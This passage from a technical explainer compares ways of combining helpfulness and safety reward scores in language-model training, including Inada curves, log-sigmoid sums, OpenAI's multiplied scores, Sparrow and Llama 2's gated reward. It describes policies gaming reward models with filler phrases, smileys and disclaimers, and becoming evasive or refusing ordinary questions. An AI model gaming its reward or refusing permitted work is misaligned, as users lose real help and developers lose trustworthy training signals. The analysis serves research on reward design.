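The steeper line on the left helps with responses that fail on both objectives. With the Inada curve on safety alone, a response at −6 on safety and −1 on helpfulness falls 2.5 points behind one at −3.5 on each, whereas the log-sigmoid sum put them nearly level. (An exponent of 2 on the safety term would do much the same for the log-sigmoid sum.)

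At high scores, the logarithm keeps growing. Suppose a policy learns to use a phrase that raises the safety score from +4 to +9 without making the response any safer. The reward rises by 0.69 under the Inada curve and by 0.018 under the log-sigmoid. With the KL coefficient of 0.2 that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, the Inada increase would in theory multiply the response's odds by 32, and the log-sigmoid increase would multiply them by 1.1.

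In Fu and colleagues' single-objective experiments, lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking. The logarithm ($\eta=1$) has no ceiling, but a larger $\eta$ would add one. At $\eta=2$, the upper part of the curve becomes $1-1/(r-\tau+1)$, which never exceeds 1. The published experiments cover only $\eta=0$ and $\eta=1$.

### The experiment

The policy and both reward models started from the same supervised fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2B. The team split Anthropic's comparisons as Wang and colleagues did, and again trained the policy only on prompts from the helpfulness data.

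Training used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, and ran for 20,000 steps. REINFORCE changes the probability of each sampled response in proportion to that response's reward minus a baseline, which a second network estimates.

The team transformed only the safety score because they wanted a less harmful model that stayed equally helpful. They trained the comparison model on the plain sum $h+s$ and tried no other weights for it, although they tried 24 combinations of $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\tau$ on validation data. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because for responses below the threshold, setting $\beta=2$ is the same as giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness. A plain sum with a well-chosen weight might have achieved some or all of the gain.

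A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the two models' responses to test prompts. It judged helpfulness on the helpfulness data and harmlessness on the harmlessness data. The preference rate counts a tie as half a win, while the win rate leaves ties out.

| Transformation of the safety score ($\tau=0$) | Harmlessness preference rate | Helpfulness preference rate | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
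|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen settings: $\beta=2$, $\eta=1$ | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| No steeper penalty: $\beta=1$, $\eta=1$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| No flattening: $\beta=2$, $\eta=0$ | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that the judge preferred the transformed model on harmlessness 75% of the time, but that figure excludes ties, which were 55% of the comparisons. Out of 100 prompts, the transformed model was more harmless on about 34 and less harmless on 11. It was more helpful on 42 and less helpful on 39, so the two models were close to equal on helpfulness.

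The sample responses suggest a larger difference. When asked about hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum wished the user a great day, added a smiley face and said it was not a doctor. It claimed not to understand a question about testing a surge protector. The model trained on the transformed rewards answered both questions, though not very well. The team interprets the disclaimers and evasions as attempts to raise the harmlessness score, and the smileys and phrases like "I hope this helps!" as attempts to raise the helpfulness score. These examples are unlikely to be typical, since the judge found the two models about equally helpful overall.

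### What the ablation can show

Removing the steeper penalty cut the helpfulness preference rate from 0.52 to 0.27. The team inspected the responses and found the model had become very evasive. Removing the flattening had a much smaller effect, making the model slightly less harmless and somewhat more helpful. Its preference rate averaged over the two objectives was 0.58, slightly higher than the 0.565 for the chosen settings, which the team had selected by win rate, a measure that ignores ties. They conclude that $\beta$ plays the more central role.

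The evasiveness is hard to explain from the formula, though. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=1$, an extra point of safety never adds more to the reward than it does in the plain sum, and above the threshold it adds less. When one response is more helpful and another is safer, this reward favours the more helpful one at least as strongly as the plain sum does, so it should not have made the model more evasive.

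The results in the appendix point to another explanation. Several of the tested settings combine $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0$ with a threshold other than zero, so they do nothing but add a constant to one of the scores, which leaves the theoretical optimum where it was. Yet the trained models differed considerably from the one trained on the plain sum:

| Change to the plain sum | Harmlessness preference rate | Helpfulness preference rate |
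|---|---:|---:|
| Add 10 to every safety score | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Add 1 to every safety score | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Subtract 5 from every safety score | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Add 5 to every helpfulness score | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Add 3 to every helpfulness score | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Inada curve on safety, chosen settings | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Adding 3 to every helpfulness score did practically as well as the chosen Inada curve, with identical win rates of 0.75 and 0.52. A constant can still affect early training, while the baseline network is learning to predict the reward, and small differences at that stage may grow. Whatever the cause, incidental effects of training evidently changed the results as much as the transformation did.

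The reported standard errors, about 0.01, are far too small to cover this variation and appear to reflect only the limited number of test prompts. Choosing the best of 24 settings adds to the problem, because the best score may come from a lucky training run. A separate test set only guards against luck in the choice of prompts. The published results don't establish that the curve itself helps, but several training runs for each setting would show whether it does.

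The team also tried 18 settings with the curve applied only to helpfulness. They report no results for transforming both scores, the version that best limits compensation in the filing-cabinet example.

### What a threshold of zero means

The other difficulty is that a threshold of $\tau=0$ may be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. In the first version of the paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe training the reward models on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero point of the scores undetermined for each prompt. They don't describe subtracting a reference score.

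With the chosen settings, adding 3 points to every safety score for the filing-cabinet question would put the full answer first, and subtracting 5 would put the refusal first.

The paper's limitations section calls the choice of $\tau$ crucial, and the results vary with it. With $\beta=2$ and $\eta=1$, raising the threshold from 0 to 5 reduced the helpfulness preference rate from 0.52 to 0.17. This may be because nearly all responses then fell below the threshold, so safety counted double for them. If so, $\beta=3$ should have made the model even more cautious, but its helpfulness preference rate was 0.57 and its harmlessness preference rate only 0.37. Some of this variation may therefore again come from training.

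Although Chirag Nagpal worked on both papers, the Inada paper mentions the log-sigmoid rule only in its discussion of related work. The team contrasts that rule's separate reference for each prompt with their own single threshold, which they found by searching, and they apparently regard the single threshold as more principled and scalable. It certainly takes less computation, since it needs no sampled responses or extra models to estimate a reference. The case that it is more principled is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score when they used zero as the threshold for every prompt.

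Fu and colleagues found that centring with sigmoid-like curves also helps the policy learn quickly at the start of training, because centred scores then cluster around zero, where these curves are steepest. When they shifted a curve to the right, the policy improved more slowly at first and exploited the reward model later.

Subtracting a reference score before applying the Inada curve would be a simple remedy. The curve would also suit a scorer whose zero point already has a meaning, such as the cost model in Safe RLHF.

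## Multiplying the scores: OpenAI's safe-completions

The rules so far add the two scores, either raw or after passing them through a curve. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI multiplied them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the reward for a response as

$$r = h\cdot s,$$

where the helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ both lie between 0 and 1. (In the earlier formulas, $h$ and $s$ were unbounded.) An answer with full marks for helpfulness and none for safety earns nothing, and neither does a perfectly safe answer that is no use to anyone.

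### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained its earlier models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same information, the electrical specifications needed to ignite a fireworks compound from a distance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered in full when the prompt read like a technical calculation, but refused outright when it began with "Tell me how to light" the compound.

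The new reward depends on what the answer contains. The safety score is 1 if the answer complies fully with OpenAI's content policy and 0 if it violates the policy severely or unmistakably. Borderline violations of low severity score between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score through either direct or indirect help. Direct help means carrying out the user's task, while indirect help means serving the user's wider interests, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safer alternative. Neither score takes into account the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer.

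When given the fireworks request, GPT-5 declined to give any numbers. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank.

### The three responses under a product

The sigmoid values from the filing-cabinet example can stand in for scores between 0 and 1. The last two columns again use a KL coefficient of $\gamma=1$ and a starting model that gives each response a third of the time.

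| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Share after training on the product | Share after training on the log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.117 | 28% | 15% |
| Partial answer | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 43% | 70% |
| Refusal | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.117 | 28% | 15% |

The log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of this product, so the two rules always rank single responses in the same order. Wang and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that a response is good on both counts, which requires the two judgements to be independent. OpenAI's scores are grades rather than probabilities, and the only reason Yuan and colleagues give for multiplying them is the effect this has.

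The trained models differ because the KL-penalised optimum depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. With the product as the reward, the partial answer scores 0.42 higher than either of the others, so training multiplies its odds against each of them by about 1.5. With the logarithm of the product, the gap is 1.52 and training multiplies the odds by about 4.6.

A weaker KL penalty can close that gap, but only for particular responses. With $\gamma$ at about 0.27, the product also gives the partial answer a 70% share. But for two bad answers with products of 0.1 and 0.001, the logarithm at $\gamma=1$ multiplies the odds of the better one by 100, while the product at $\gamma=0.27$ multiplies them by only 1.4. For two good answers with products of 0.9 and 0.5, the factors are 1.8 for the logarithm and 4.4 for the product. Training on the product therefore separates good answers from each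 other more strongly than training on the logarithm does, but it barely separates bad answers from terrible ones.

The average product and the average logarithm can rank models differently for the same reason. Since the product cannot fall below zero, no answer can score more than 1 point below a perfect one, however bad it is. Compare a model whose answers always score 0.4 with one whose answers score 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half. The second has a higher average product, 0.45 against 0.40, but a much lower average logarithm, −3.5 against −0.9.

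Multiplication limits compensation within a single answer, but it lets good answers to harmless prompts offset harmful ones more easily than the log-sigmoid sum does. Suppose an answer about weapons falls from the reference's safety level to a raw score of −4, or from 0.5 to 0.018 on the bounded scale. Under the log-sigmoid sum, five gardening answers must each improve from the reference level to perfect safety to make up for this. Under the product, if all the answers are fully helpful, one is enough, since it gains 0.50 and the weapons answer loses 0.48.

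The lower limit is useful because it keeps the reward bounded above and below, as Fu and colleagues recommended for stable training.

### Mild violations can still pay

Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy. Multiplying the scores removes the whole reward only when a violation scores zero for safety. A fully helpful answer with a mild violation that lowers its safety score to 0.8 earns 0.8, while an answer that follows the policy perfectly but scores 0.7 for helpfulness earns 0.7. Training therefore favours the answer with the mild violation.

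Helpfulness can make up for only a limited loss of safety, because the helpfulness score cannot exceed 1, so the reward can never exceed the safety score. A developer could rule out this trade by using a safety score of either 0 or 1. The product would then equal the helpfulness score for safe answers and 0 for the rest. But the reward would no longer distinguish a small lapse from a dangerous one, which OpenAI wanted it to do.

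### Why a refusal has to be worth something

Raising the safety score by 0.1 adds $0.1h$ to the reward, so when $h$ is close to zero, a safer response adds almost nothing. If a bare "I can't help with that" counted as completely unhelpful, it would receive a reward of zero, the same as full instructions for building a bomb, and training would not favor the refusal.

Indirect helpfulness solves this problem. Suppose a refusal that includes reasons and a legal alternative scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.3, and the reward for the bomb instructions is still zero.

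The helpfulness score given to a good refusal also determines how serious a violation must be before refusing gets a higher reward than complying. If the refusal scores 0.3, a fully helpful answer gets a higher reward as long as its safety score is above 0.3. If the refusal scored 0.6, the answer's safety score would have to be above 0.6. A developer can thus make the model more cautious by giving refusals higher helpfulness scores. But a refusal scored at 0.6 would also get a higher reward than a completely safe partial answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5. The rule has no explicit weights, so much of the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on how the helpfulness scorer compares a polite refusal with partial help.

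A related problem is that training has nothing to reinforce if every response the model samples for a prompt scores zero. OpenAI's supervised stage, which comes before reinforcement learning, should make this less common. It trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that redirects the user. A model that already writes redirecting refusals will usually sample some with a reward above zero.

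### The experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions with refusal training in two pairs of models. In the matched pair, both models resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and differed only in their safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the user's intent was unclear). It also graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The helpfulness averages include only the safe answers.

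In the matched pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks because the rating scale measures much the same indirect helpfulness that the new reward encourages. It gives a flat refusal 1 and a response with concrete, appropriate alternatives 3. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

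On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the matched safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity. Sometimes rewarding mild violations could produce this pattern, but so could the changes in policy and training examples.

For an independent check, three to five people compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement of what was safe.

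| Pair | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Matched | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Production | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production | Safe-completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. They rated a third fewer of these models' answers as clearly unsafe in the matched pair, and half as many in the production pair. These ratings are the strongest evidence for the method because they don't depend on OpenAI's policy or its automatic graders.

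GPT-5 Thinking and o3 differed most in severity on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages leave out the safe answers, and the two models differed in many ways besides safety training. The models in the matched pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

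None of this isolates the effect of multiplying the scores. OpenAI also changed the supervised examples, which had taught the model only to comply or refuse, and rewrote the policy on illicit behaviour so that the test became whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, a model may outline car thieves' common methods but may not give targeted instructions. It should still refuse anyone who states a clear intent to cause harm. Either change could make a model more helpful with borderline requests, whatever reward was used. A test of multiplication alone would keep the examples and the policy fixed and compare $h\cdot s$ with a weighted sum of the same two scores.

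### Later OpenAI models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), every GPT-5 model used safe-completions. OpenAI credits the method for making the faster, non-reasoning model significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests. That model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation outputs and found low-severity violations.

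OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports safety and excessive refusals separately, so the trade-off is visible. On biology prompts, the flagship GPT-5.6 model gave safe answers to 91.1% of dual-use requests, down from 92.6% for GPT-5.5. It avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of benign requests, up from 91.7%. OpenAI describes adding training data where earlier models had refused too much or too little, and does not attribute any of the shift to the form of the reward.

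By September 2026, OpenAI was using "Safe Completions" as the heading for its main content tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with separate versions for users under 18 and for agents that take actions. The main measure, the safe completion rate, is how often the model's responses and actions comply with policy. A useless refusal would count as a success, so the rate corresponds to the safety score alone, not to the product of the safety and helpfulness scores. OpenAI measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. The training sections of the 2026 system cards describe reinforcement learning only in general terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies the scores.

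*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark from outside OpenAI, tests the same behaviour with sets of prompts that keep the task fixed but vary the apparent intent. Models sometimes gave abstract but still unsafe answers, and sometimes behaved differently after a minor rewording, much as o3 did with the fireworks request. Averages over single prompts hid this inconsistency. Multiplying the scores does not lower the reward for an unsafe overview if the safety scorer wrongly gives it full marks as harmless general information.

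### An earlier product: Sparrow

DeepMind had multiplied helpfulness and safety scores in 2022 for Sparrow, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used the product to choose among finished answers. Sparrow wrote eight answers to each message, half of them based on search results, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

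$$R_{\text{rerank}}=\frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}}+e^{\mathrm{AVG}(R_{pr})}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

$R_{pr}$ is the score from a model of people's preferences, and $\mathrm{AVG}(R_{pr})$ is its average over a validation set. The fraction is the sigmoid of $R_{pr} - \mathrm{AVG}(R_{pr})$. Each $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the answer follows one of $n$ rules, such as not making threats or not offering financial advice. The second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

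The first factor resembles the centred sigmoid that Wang and colleagues later used, but it uses the same average for every prompt. The Inada curve's single threshold has the same weakness. Sparrow's preference scores did have a rough absolute meaning, though, because raters could mark all the answers in a comparison as poor, and training then pushed those answers' scores below zero.

Because of the geometric mean, a single violation lowers the score much less than it would under OpenAI's product. Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow on 23 rules. If an answer has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22, the geometric mean is $0.01^{1/23}$, or about 0.82. The almost certain violation therefore lowers the score by only 18%, compared with 99% without the root. An answer with this violation and a preference factor of 0.62 would beat a flawless answer with a factor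 of 0.50. As a developer adds rules, breaking any one of them lowers the score less, so a popular answer can more easily win despite a violation.

For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues normalised the preference score and the average rule score separately, because their ranges differed, and then added them along with small programmed rewards for valid and concise answers. Combining this training with reranking worked best. When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. In a simpler setup without search or reranking, training on preferences alone made answers more popular but increased violations, and adding the rule reward reduced them. These comparisons varied which scores the training used, so they don't show whether multiplying the scores would have worked better than adding them.

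### Exponents as weights

A plain product treats both scores alike, and a developer who wants to favour one of them has to use exponents, as with weights on the log-sigmoid terms. Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, combine a quality score $q$ and a safety score $s$ as

$$r=q^{\alpha\beta}\,s^{(1-\alpha)\beta},\qquad \alpha=0.6,\quad \beta=10,$$

which works out to $q^6s^4$. Halving the quality divides the reward by 64, and halving the safety divides it by 16. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance. The constant $\beta$ leaves the ranking of single responses unchanged but makes the reward fall away steeply below perfection, so that an answer with 0.9 on both earns just 0.35.

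Orme and colleagues say that this form prevents a gain on one objective from making up for a deficiency on the other, but it does so only for large deficiencies. For example, a rise in quality from 0.80 to 0.93 fully offsets a fall in safety from 1.0 to 0.8. They handle serious failures with a separate condition, which sets the whole reward to zero if any critical safety measure, such as the one for violent content, falls below a threshold (0.8, for example).

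The threshold can matter more than the formula. With the filing-cabinet scores, the partial answer would earn 0.044, the full answer 0.0002 and the refusal about 0.000003. If the safety score were also a critical measure with a threshold of 0.8, the full and partial answers would both drop to zero and the refusal would win. (The example's scores are relative to a middling reference answer, so a real threshold on an absolute scale could fall elsewhere.)

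SafeCtrl-RL uses its reward to train a small agent, not the language model itself. The agent rewrites the model's instructions and has it try again until the answer is good enough. Across four open models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, the average score, which is the same $q^6s^4$ that the agent learned to maximise, rose from 0.305 without the agent to 0.818 with it. The best fixed way of rewriting the instructions reached 0.807, so letting the agent choose between methods added little on average. The experiment did not compare ways of combining scores.

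### Roots and floors

*C-MORAL* uses a geometric mean for molecule design because this mean behaves somewhat like taking the lowest score. The resemblance is loose with two scores. For example, the full answer's lowest score is 0.119, but its geometric mean is 0.34.

Taking the square root of the product strengthens the training signal near zero. If an answer scores 0.01 for helpfulness and its safety score rises from 0.5 to 1, the product grows by 0.005 and its square root by 0.029. If the helpfulness score is exactly zero, however, both remain zero no matter how safe the answer becomes.

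ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR*, which chooses and orders the products and videos in a shopping feed, avoids exact zeros by putting its small floor under each rescaled score $\bar R_v$:

$$r=\prod_v \max\!\big(10^{-4},\,\bar R_v\big)^{w_v},\qquad \sum_v w_v=1.$$

The four objectives are clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. If they had equal weights, coming last on one of them would multiply the list's reward by $(10^{-4})^{1/4}=0.1$, but the list could still gain from improving on the other three.

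The full system also gives some evidence on how geometric means compare with other rules. With the geometric mean, the reward model scored the system's lists 31% higher on orders and 29% higher on sales value than the lists users had actually seen. With GDPO, which standardises each objective before combining them, the gains were 25% and 11%. GDPO did better on clicks, at 15% against 8%, and its gains were more even across the three objectives. These are differences in scores from the reward model used in training, not forecasts of actual clicks, orders or sales. GDPO's gain on the sales-value score also varied by about 10 percentage points from day to day.

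A chat developer could adopt the floor so that a helpfulness score of zero doesn't hide differences in safety, but should apply it only to helpfulness. With helpfulness floored at 0.05, raising a useless answer's safety score from 0.2 to 1 would raise its reward from 0.01 to 0.05. If safety had a floor, two answers containing equally dangerous instructions would no longer both earn zero, and the more helpful one would earn more.

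## Llama 2: choosing one score, then logit and whitening

Weighted sums, curves and products all let both scores affect the reward for every response. Meta did something different for Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of the open models it released in July 2023. For each response, Meta's rule picks either the safety score or the helpfulness score and ignores the other. Touvron and colleagues define the chosen score as

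$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores after a sigmoid, so both lie between 0 and 1. The reward used in training is then

$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Touvron and colleagues set the coefficient $\gamma$, which they call $\beta$, to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for the models with 34 and 70 billion parameters.

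Meta tagged the prompts in its training data that might provoke an unsafe response, and used only the safety score for responses to them. For all other prompts, it used the helpfulness score unless the safety score was below 0.15, in which case it used the safety score instead. The threshold catches dangerous responses to prompts that looked harmless.

### What the logit undoes

A response with a raw score of 3.9 gets 0.98 after the sigmoid, and one with a raw score of 6.2 gets 0.998. The gate needs these bounded values because its threshold, 0.15, is on the same scale (it corresponds to a raw score of −1.73). Once the gate has picked a score, the logit turns 0.98 and 0.998 back into 3.9 and 6.2. Touvron and colleagues explain that the logit shows that they whiten the "final linear scores". The bounded values therefore matter only for the gate, and training uses the raw score from whichever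 model the gate picked.

The log-sigmoid sum instead compresses differences between high scores. It gives these two responses −0.020 and −0.002, a gap of 0.018, compared with 2.3 under the logit. A policy trained with Meta's rule can therefore keep increasing its reward by making excellent responses score slightly higher, and Wang and colleagues expect it to start exploiting the scorer's errors at those high scores.

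Touvron and colleagues checked for that problem by also scoring their models with a more general reward model, trained on open-source preference data. They saw no divergence between its scores and those of their own reward models. They suspect that frequent updates helped, since they collected comparisons of the latest models' responses every week and used them to retrain the reward models.

### What whitening does to the KL penalty

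Whitening subtracts the batch's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If the chosen scores in a batch have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 5 becomes 2 and a score of −1 stays −1. The ranking of the responses doesn't change. Meta's batches contained 512 responses.

Meta says it whitens the scores for stability and to balance them properly with the KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 is a much weaker restraint when the scores of responses typically differ by 10 points than when they differ by 1. After whitening, the standard deviation is always 1, so a given coefficient has the same strength relative to the spread of scores. With $\gamma=0.01$, making a response a thousand times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 0.07 standard deviations of reward.

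Meta had reason to expect the spread of its scores to change, because it kept retraining the scorers and experimented with their loss. Annotators had marked how strongly they preferred each chosen response, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". The team used these marks to add a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-m\big).$$

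In the version with larger margins, $m$ was 3 for a significantly better response and 0 for a negligibly better one. A clearly better response then had to lead by 3 points before its loss fell to what a tie would ordinarily cost. The margin raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy by only about half a point, from 62.5% to 62.9%. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, and the team warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. (With a margin in the loss, the sigmoid of a score difference is no longer a straightforward estimate of how often judges would prefer one response.)

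However, whitening can weaken the KL penalty as training goes on. Suppose the policy's responses become more alike and the standard deviation of their scores falls from 2 to 0.5. A half-point difference in raw score then becomes a whitened difference of 1 instead of 0.25. On the raw scale, this is equivalent to cutting the KL coefficient from 0.02 to 0.005, at a point when the remaining differences are small and perhaps mostly noise. Meta limited the potential damage by training for only 200 to 400 iterations and using held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

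### The filing cabinet, with and without a tag

An annotator might or might not tag a request to open a locked filing cabinet. The table shows each response's reward before whitening and its share after training. Training uses a KL coefficient of 1 and starts from a model that gives each response a third of the time.

| Response | $R_h$ | $R_s$ | Reward, untagged | Share | Reward, tagged | Share |
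|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 0.982 | 0.119 | −2 | 5% | −2 | 0.2% |
| Partial answer | 0.731 | 0.731 | +1 | 91% | +1 | 5% |
| Refusal | 0.119 | 0.982 | −2 | 5% | +4 | 95% |

Without a tag, the full answer fails the threshold and receives its safety score, while the other two receive their helpfulness scores. The partial answer leads by 3 points, more than under the log-sigmoid sum. With a tag, all three receive their safety scores, as they would in training on safety alone, and the refusal leads by 3 points.

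If these six rewards made up a whole batch, their mean would be 0 and their standard deviation 2.24. Whitening would turn −2, +1 and +4 into −0.89, +0.45 and +1.79 and leave both rankings unchanged.

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness can't make up for a safety failure, but a safe response also isn't penalized for being useless. On an untagged prompt, the safety score doesn't affect the reward unless it falls below the threshold, so responses with safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 get the same reward if their helpfulness scores are equal.

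### Around the threshold

The reward can jump when a response's safety score crosses 0.15. Suppose a slightly reworded version of the full answer had a safety score of 0.16 instead of 0.119. Its raw safety score would rise by only a third of a point, from −2 to −1.66, but its reward on the untagged prompt would rise from −2 to +4, above the partial answer's. Training would then favour a response barely less dangerous than one it was suppressing. A reward model's raw score can easily vary by a third of a point between paraphrases.

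The jump can also lower the reward when a response becomes safer. Suppose an unsafe, unhelpful response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05. The gate selects the safety score, and the reward is −1.8. If the same response became perfectly safe, the gate would select the helpfulness score, and the reward would drop to −2.9. Any response with a helpfulness score below 0.15 loses reward as its safety score rises past that threshold.

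The rule does not strictly put safety first, because an unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.14 ranks above a safe but nearly useless one. To make safety a strict priority, a developer could give every response that fails the threshold a reward below the lowest helpfulness score in the batch.

These comparisons also depend on where each scorer's zero lies. On an untagged prompt, the gate compares the safety scores of some responses with the helpfulness scores of others. But preference comparisons do not determine the zero of the helpfulness score for each prompt. Suppose the helpfulness model scored every response to the filing-cabinet question 4 points lower. The partial answer would fall to −3 and the refusal to −6, while the full answer would keep its safety score of −2. The full answer would then have the highest reward, even though it is the only response the gate identified as unsafe.

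Two facts make an error that large less likely, but don't rule it out. Average scores from both of Meta's reward models rose with the quality ratings that people gave to single responses, so scores were somewhat comparable across prompts. The safety model, unlike the helpfulness model, was also trained on labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe, which give its zero score a definite meaning.

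### One batch, two scales

The formula whitens the chosen scores together, after the gate has mixed them, so whitening does not put the two scorers on an equal footing. It would have done so if Meta had whitened each scorer's rewards separately.

For example, a batch might contain four responses. Two answer tagged prompts and have raw safety scores of +5 and −5, and two answer untagged prompts and have raw helpfulness scores of +1 and −1. Whitening subtracts the batch mean of 0 and divides by the standard deviation of 3.6, which gives +1.39 and −1.39 for the tagged prompts and +0.28 and −0.28 for the untagged ones. The gap between the safety scores is still five times the gap between the helpfulness scores, so the safety scores have five times the influence on the update. Some 2026 methods normalise the two kinds of score separately, which would give +1 and −1 for each pair.

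PPO's value network can learn that one kind of prompt gets higher rewards on average, which corrects for a difference in the two scorers' means but not in their spreads. The balance between helpfulness and safety in Llama 2-Chat therefore depended partly on the share of prompts with a tag and the relative spread of the two scorers, neither of which appears in the formula.

### Why Meta trained two scorers

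Touvron and colleagues argue that a single reward model would have to do two jobs at once, choosing the better response and telling adversarial prompts from safe ones. Separate models make the task easier. The paper supports this with each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons:

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, chosen response significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
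| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, chosen response significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each reward model did best on its own objective. Overall accuracy was low, given that guessing would give 50%, partly because many of the pairs were close. When annotators called the preferred response only negligibly better, both models were right about 55% of the time on safety. GPT-4, choosing between the same responses, was right 58.1% of the time on safety and 58.6% on helpfulness.

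The gap between the two models on safety is surprisingly small, probably because of their training data. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data from its safety comparisons and open-source datasets. The safety model's data included 10% helpfulness comparisons, which especially improved its accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. Because the helpfulness model learned something about safety, safety still has some influence on the reward when the gate selects the helpfulness score.

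The table shows that the two models specialised, but the paper gives no accuracy for a single model trained on both objectives, so we can't tell whether specialising was necessary. Bai and colleagues had found that one large enough model could handle a mixture of both kinds of data fairly well.

The safety data had a built-in priority for safety. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was. The team left out pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that safer responses would also be the ones people preferred.

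### How much the threshold lets through

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe. But only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low, so the threshold would miss the other 45%.

If the test set has the same mix of pairs as the rest of the safety data, about 440 of every 1,000 responses are unsafe. The threshold would flag about 272 responses, 242 of them unsafe and 30 safe, and would miss the other 198 unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, those 198 would be scored on helpfulness alone.

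Meta could have caught far more unsafe responses with a higher threshold. At 0.5, the safety model identified 90.4% of them, up from 73.0% without an extra loss term that used the safety labels. But a higher threshold would also have flagged more safe responses, which would then have lost their helpfulness reward. The choice of 0.15 suggests that Meta relied mainly on the tags to protect against harm and wanted the threshold to apply only when the safety model was fairly sure a response was unsafe.

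The 45% measures the scorer more than the trained model's behaviour. Annotators wrote the prompts in the safety data to provoke unsafe responses, so most prompts like them would presumably be tagged in training, and the threshold doesn't affect tagged prompts. It matters for dangerous responses to untagged prompts, which the safety model could be better or worse at recognising than those in the safety data.

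### Meta's own examples, scored with the rule

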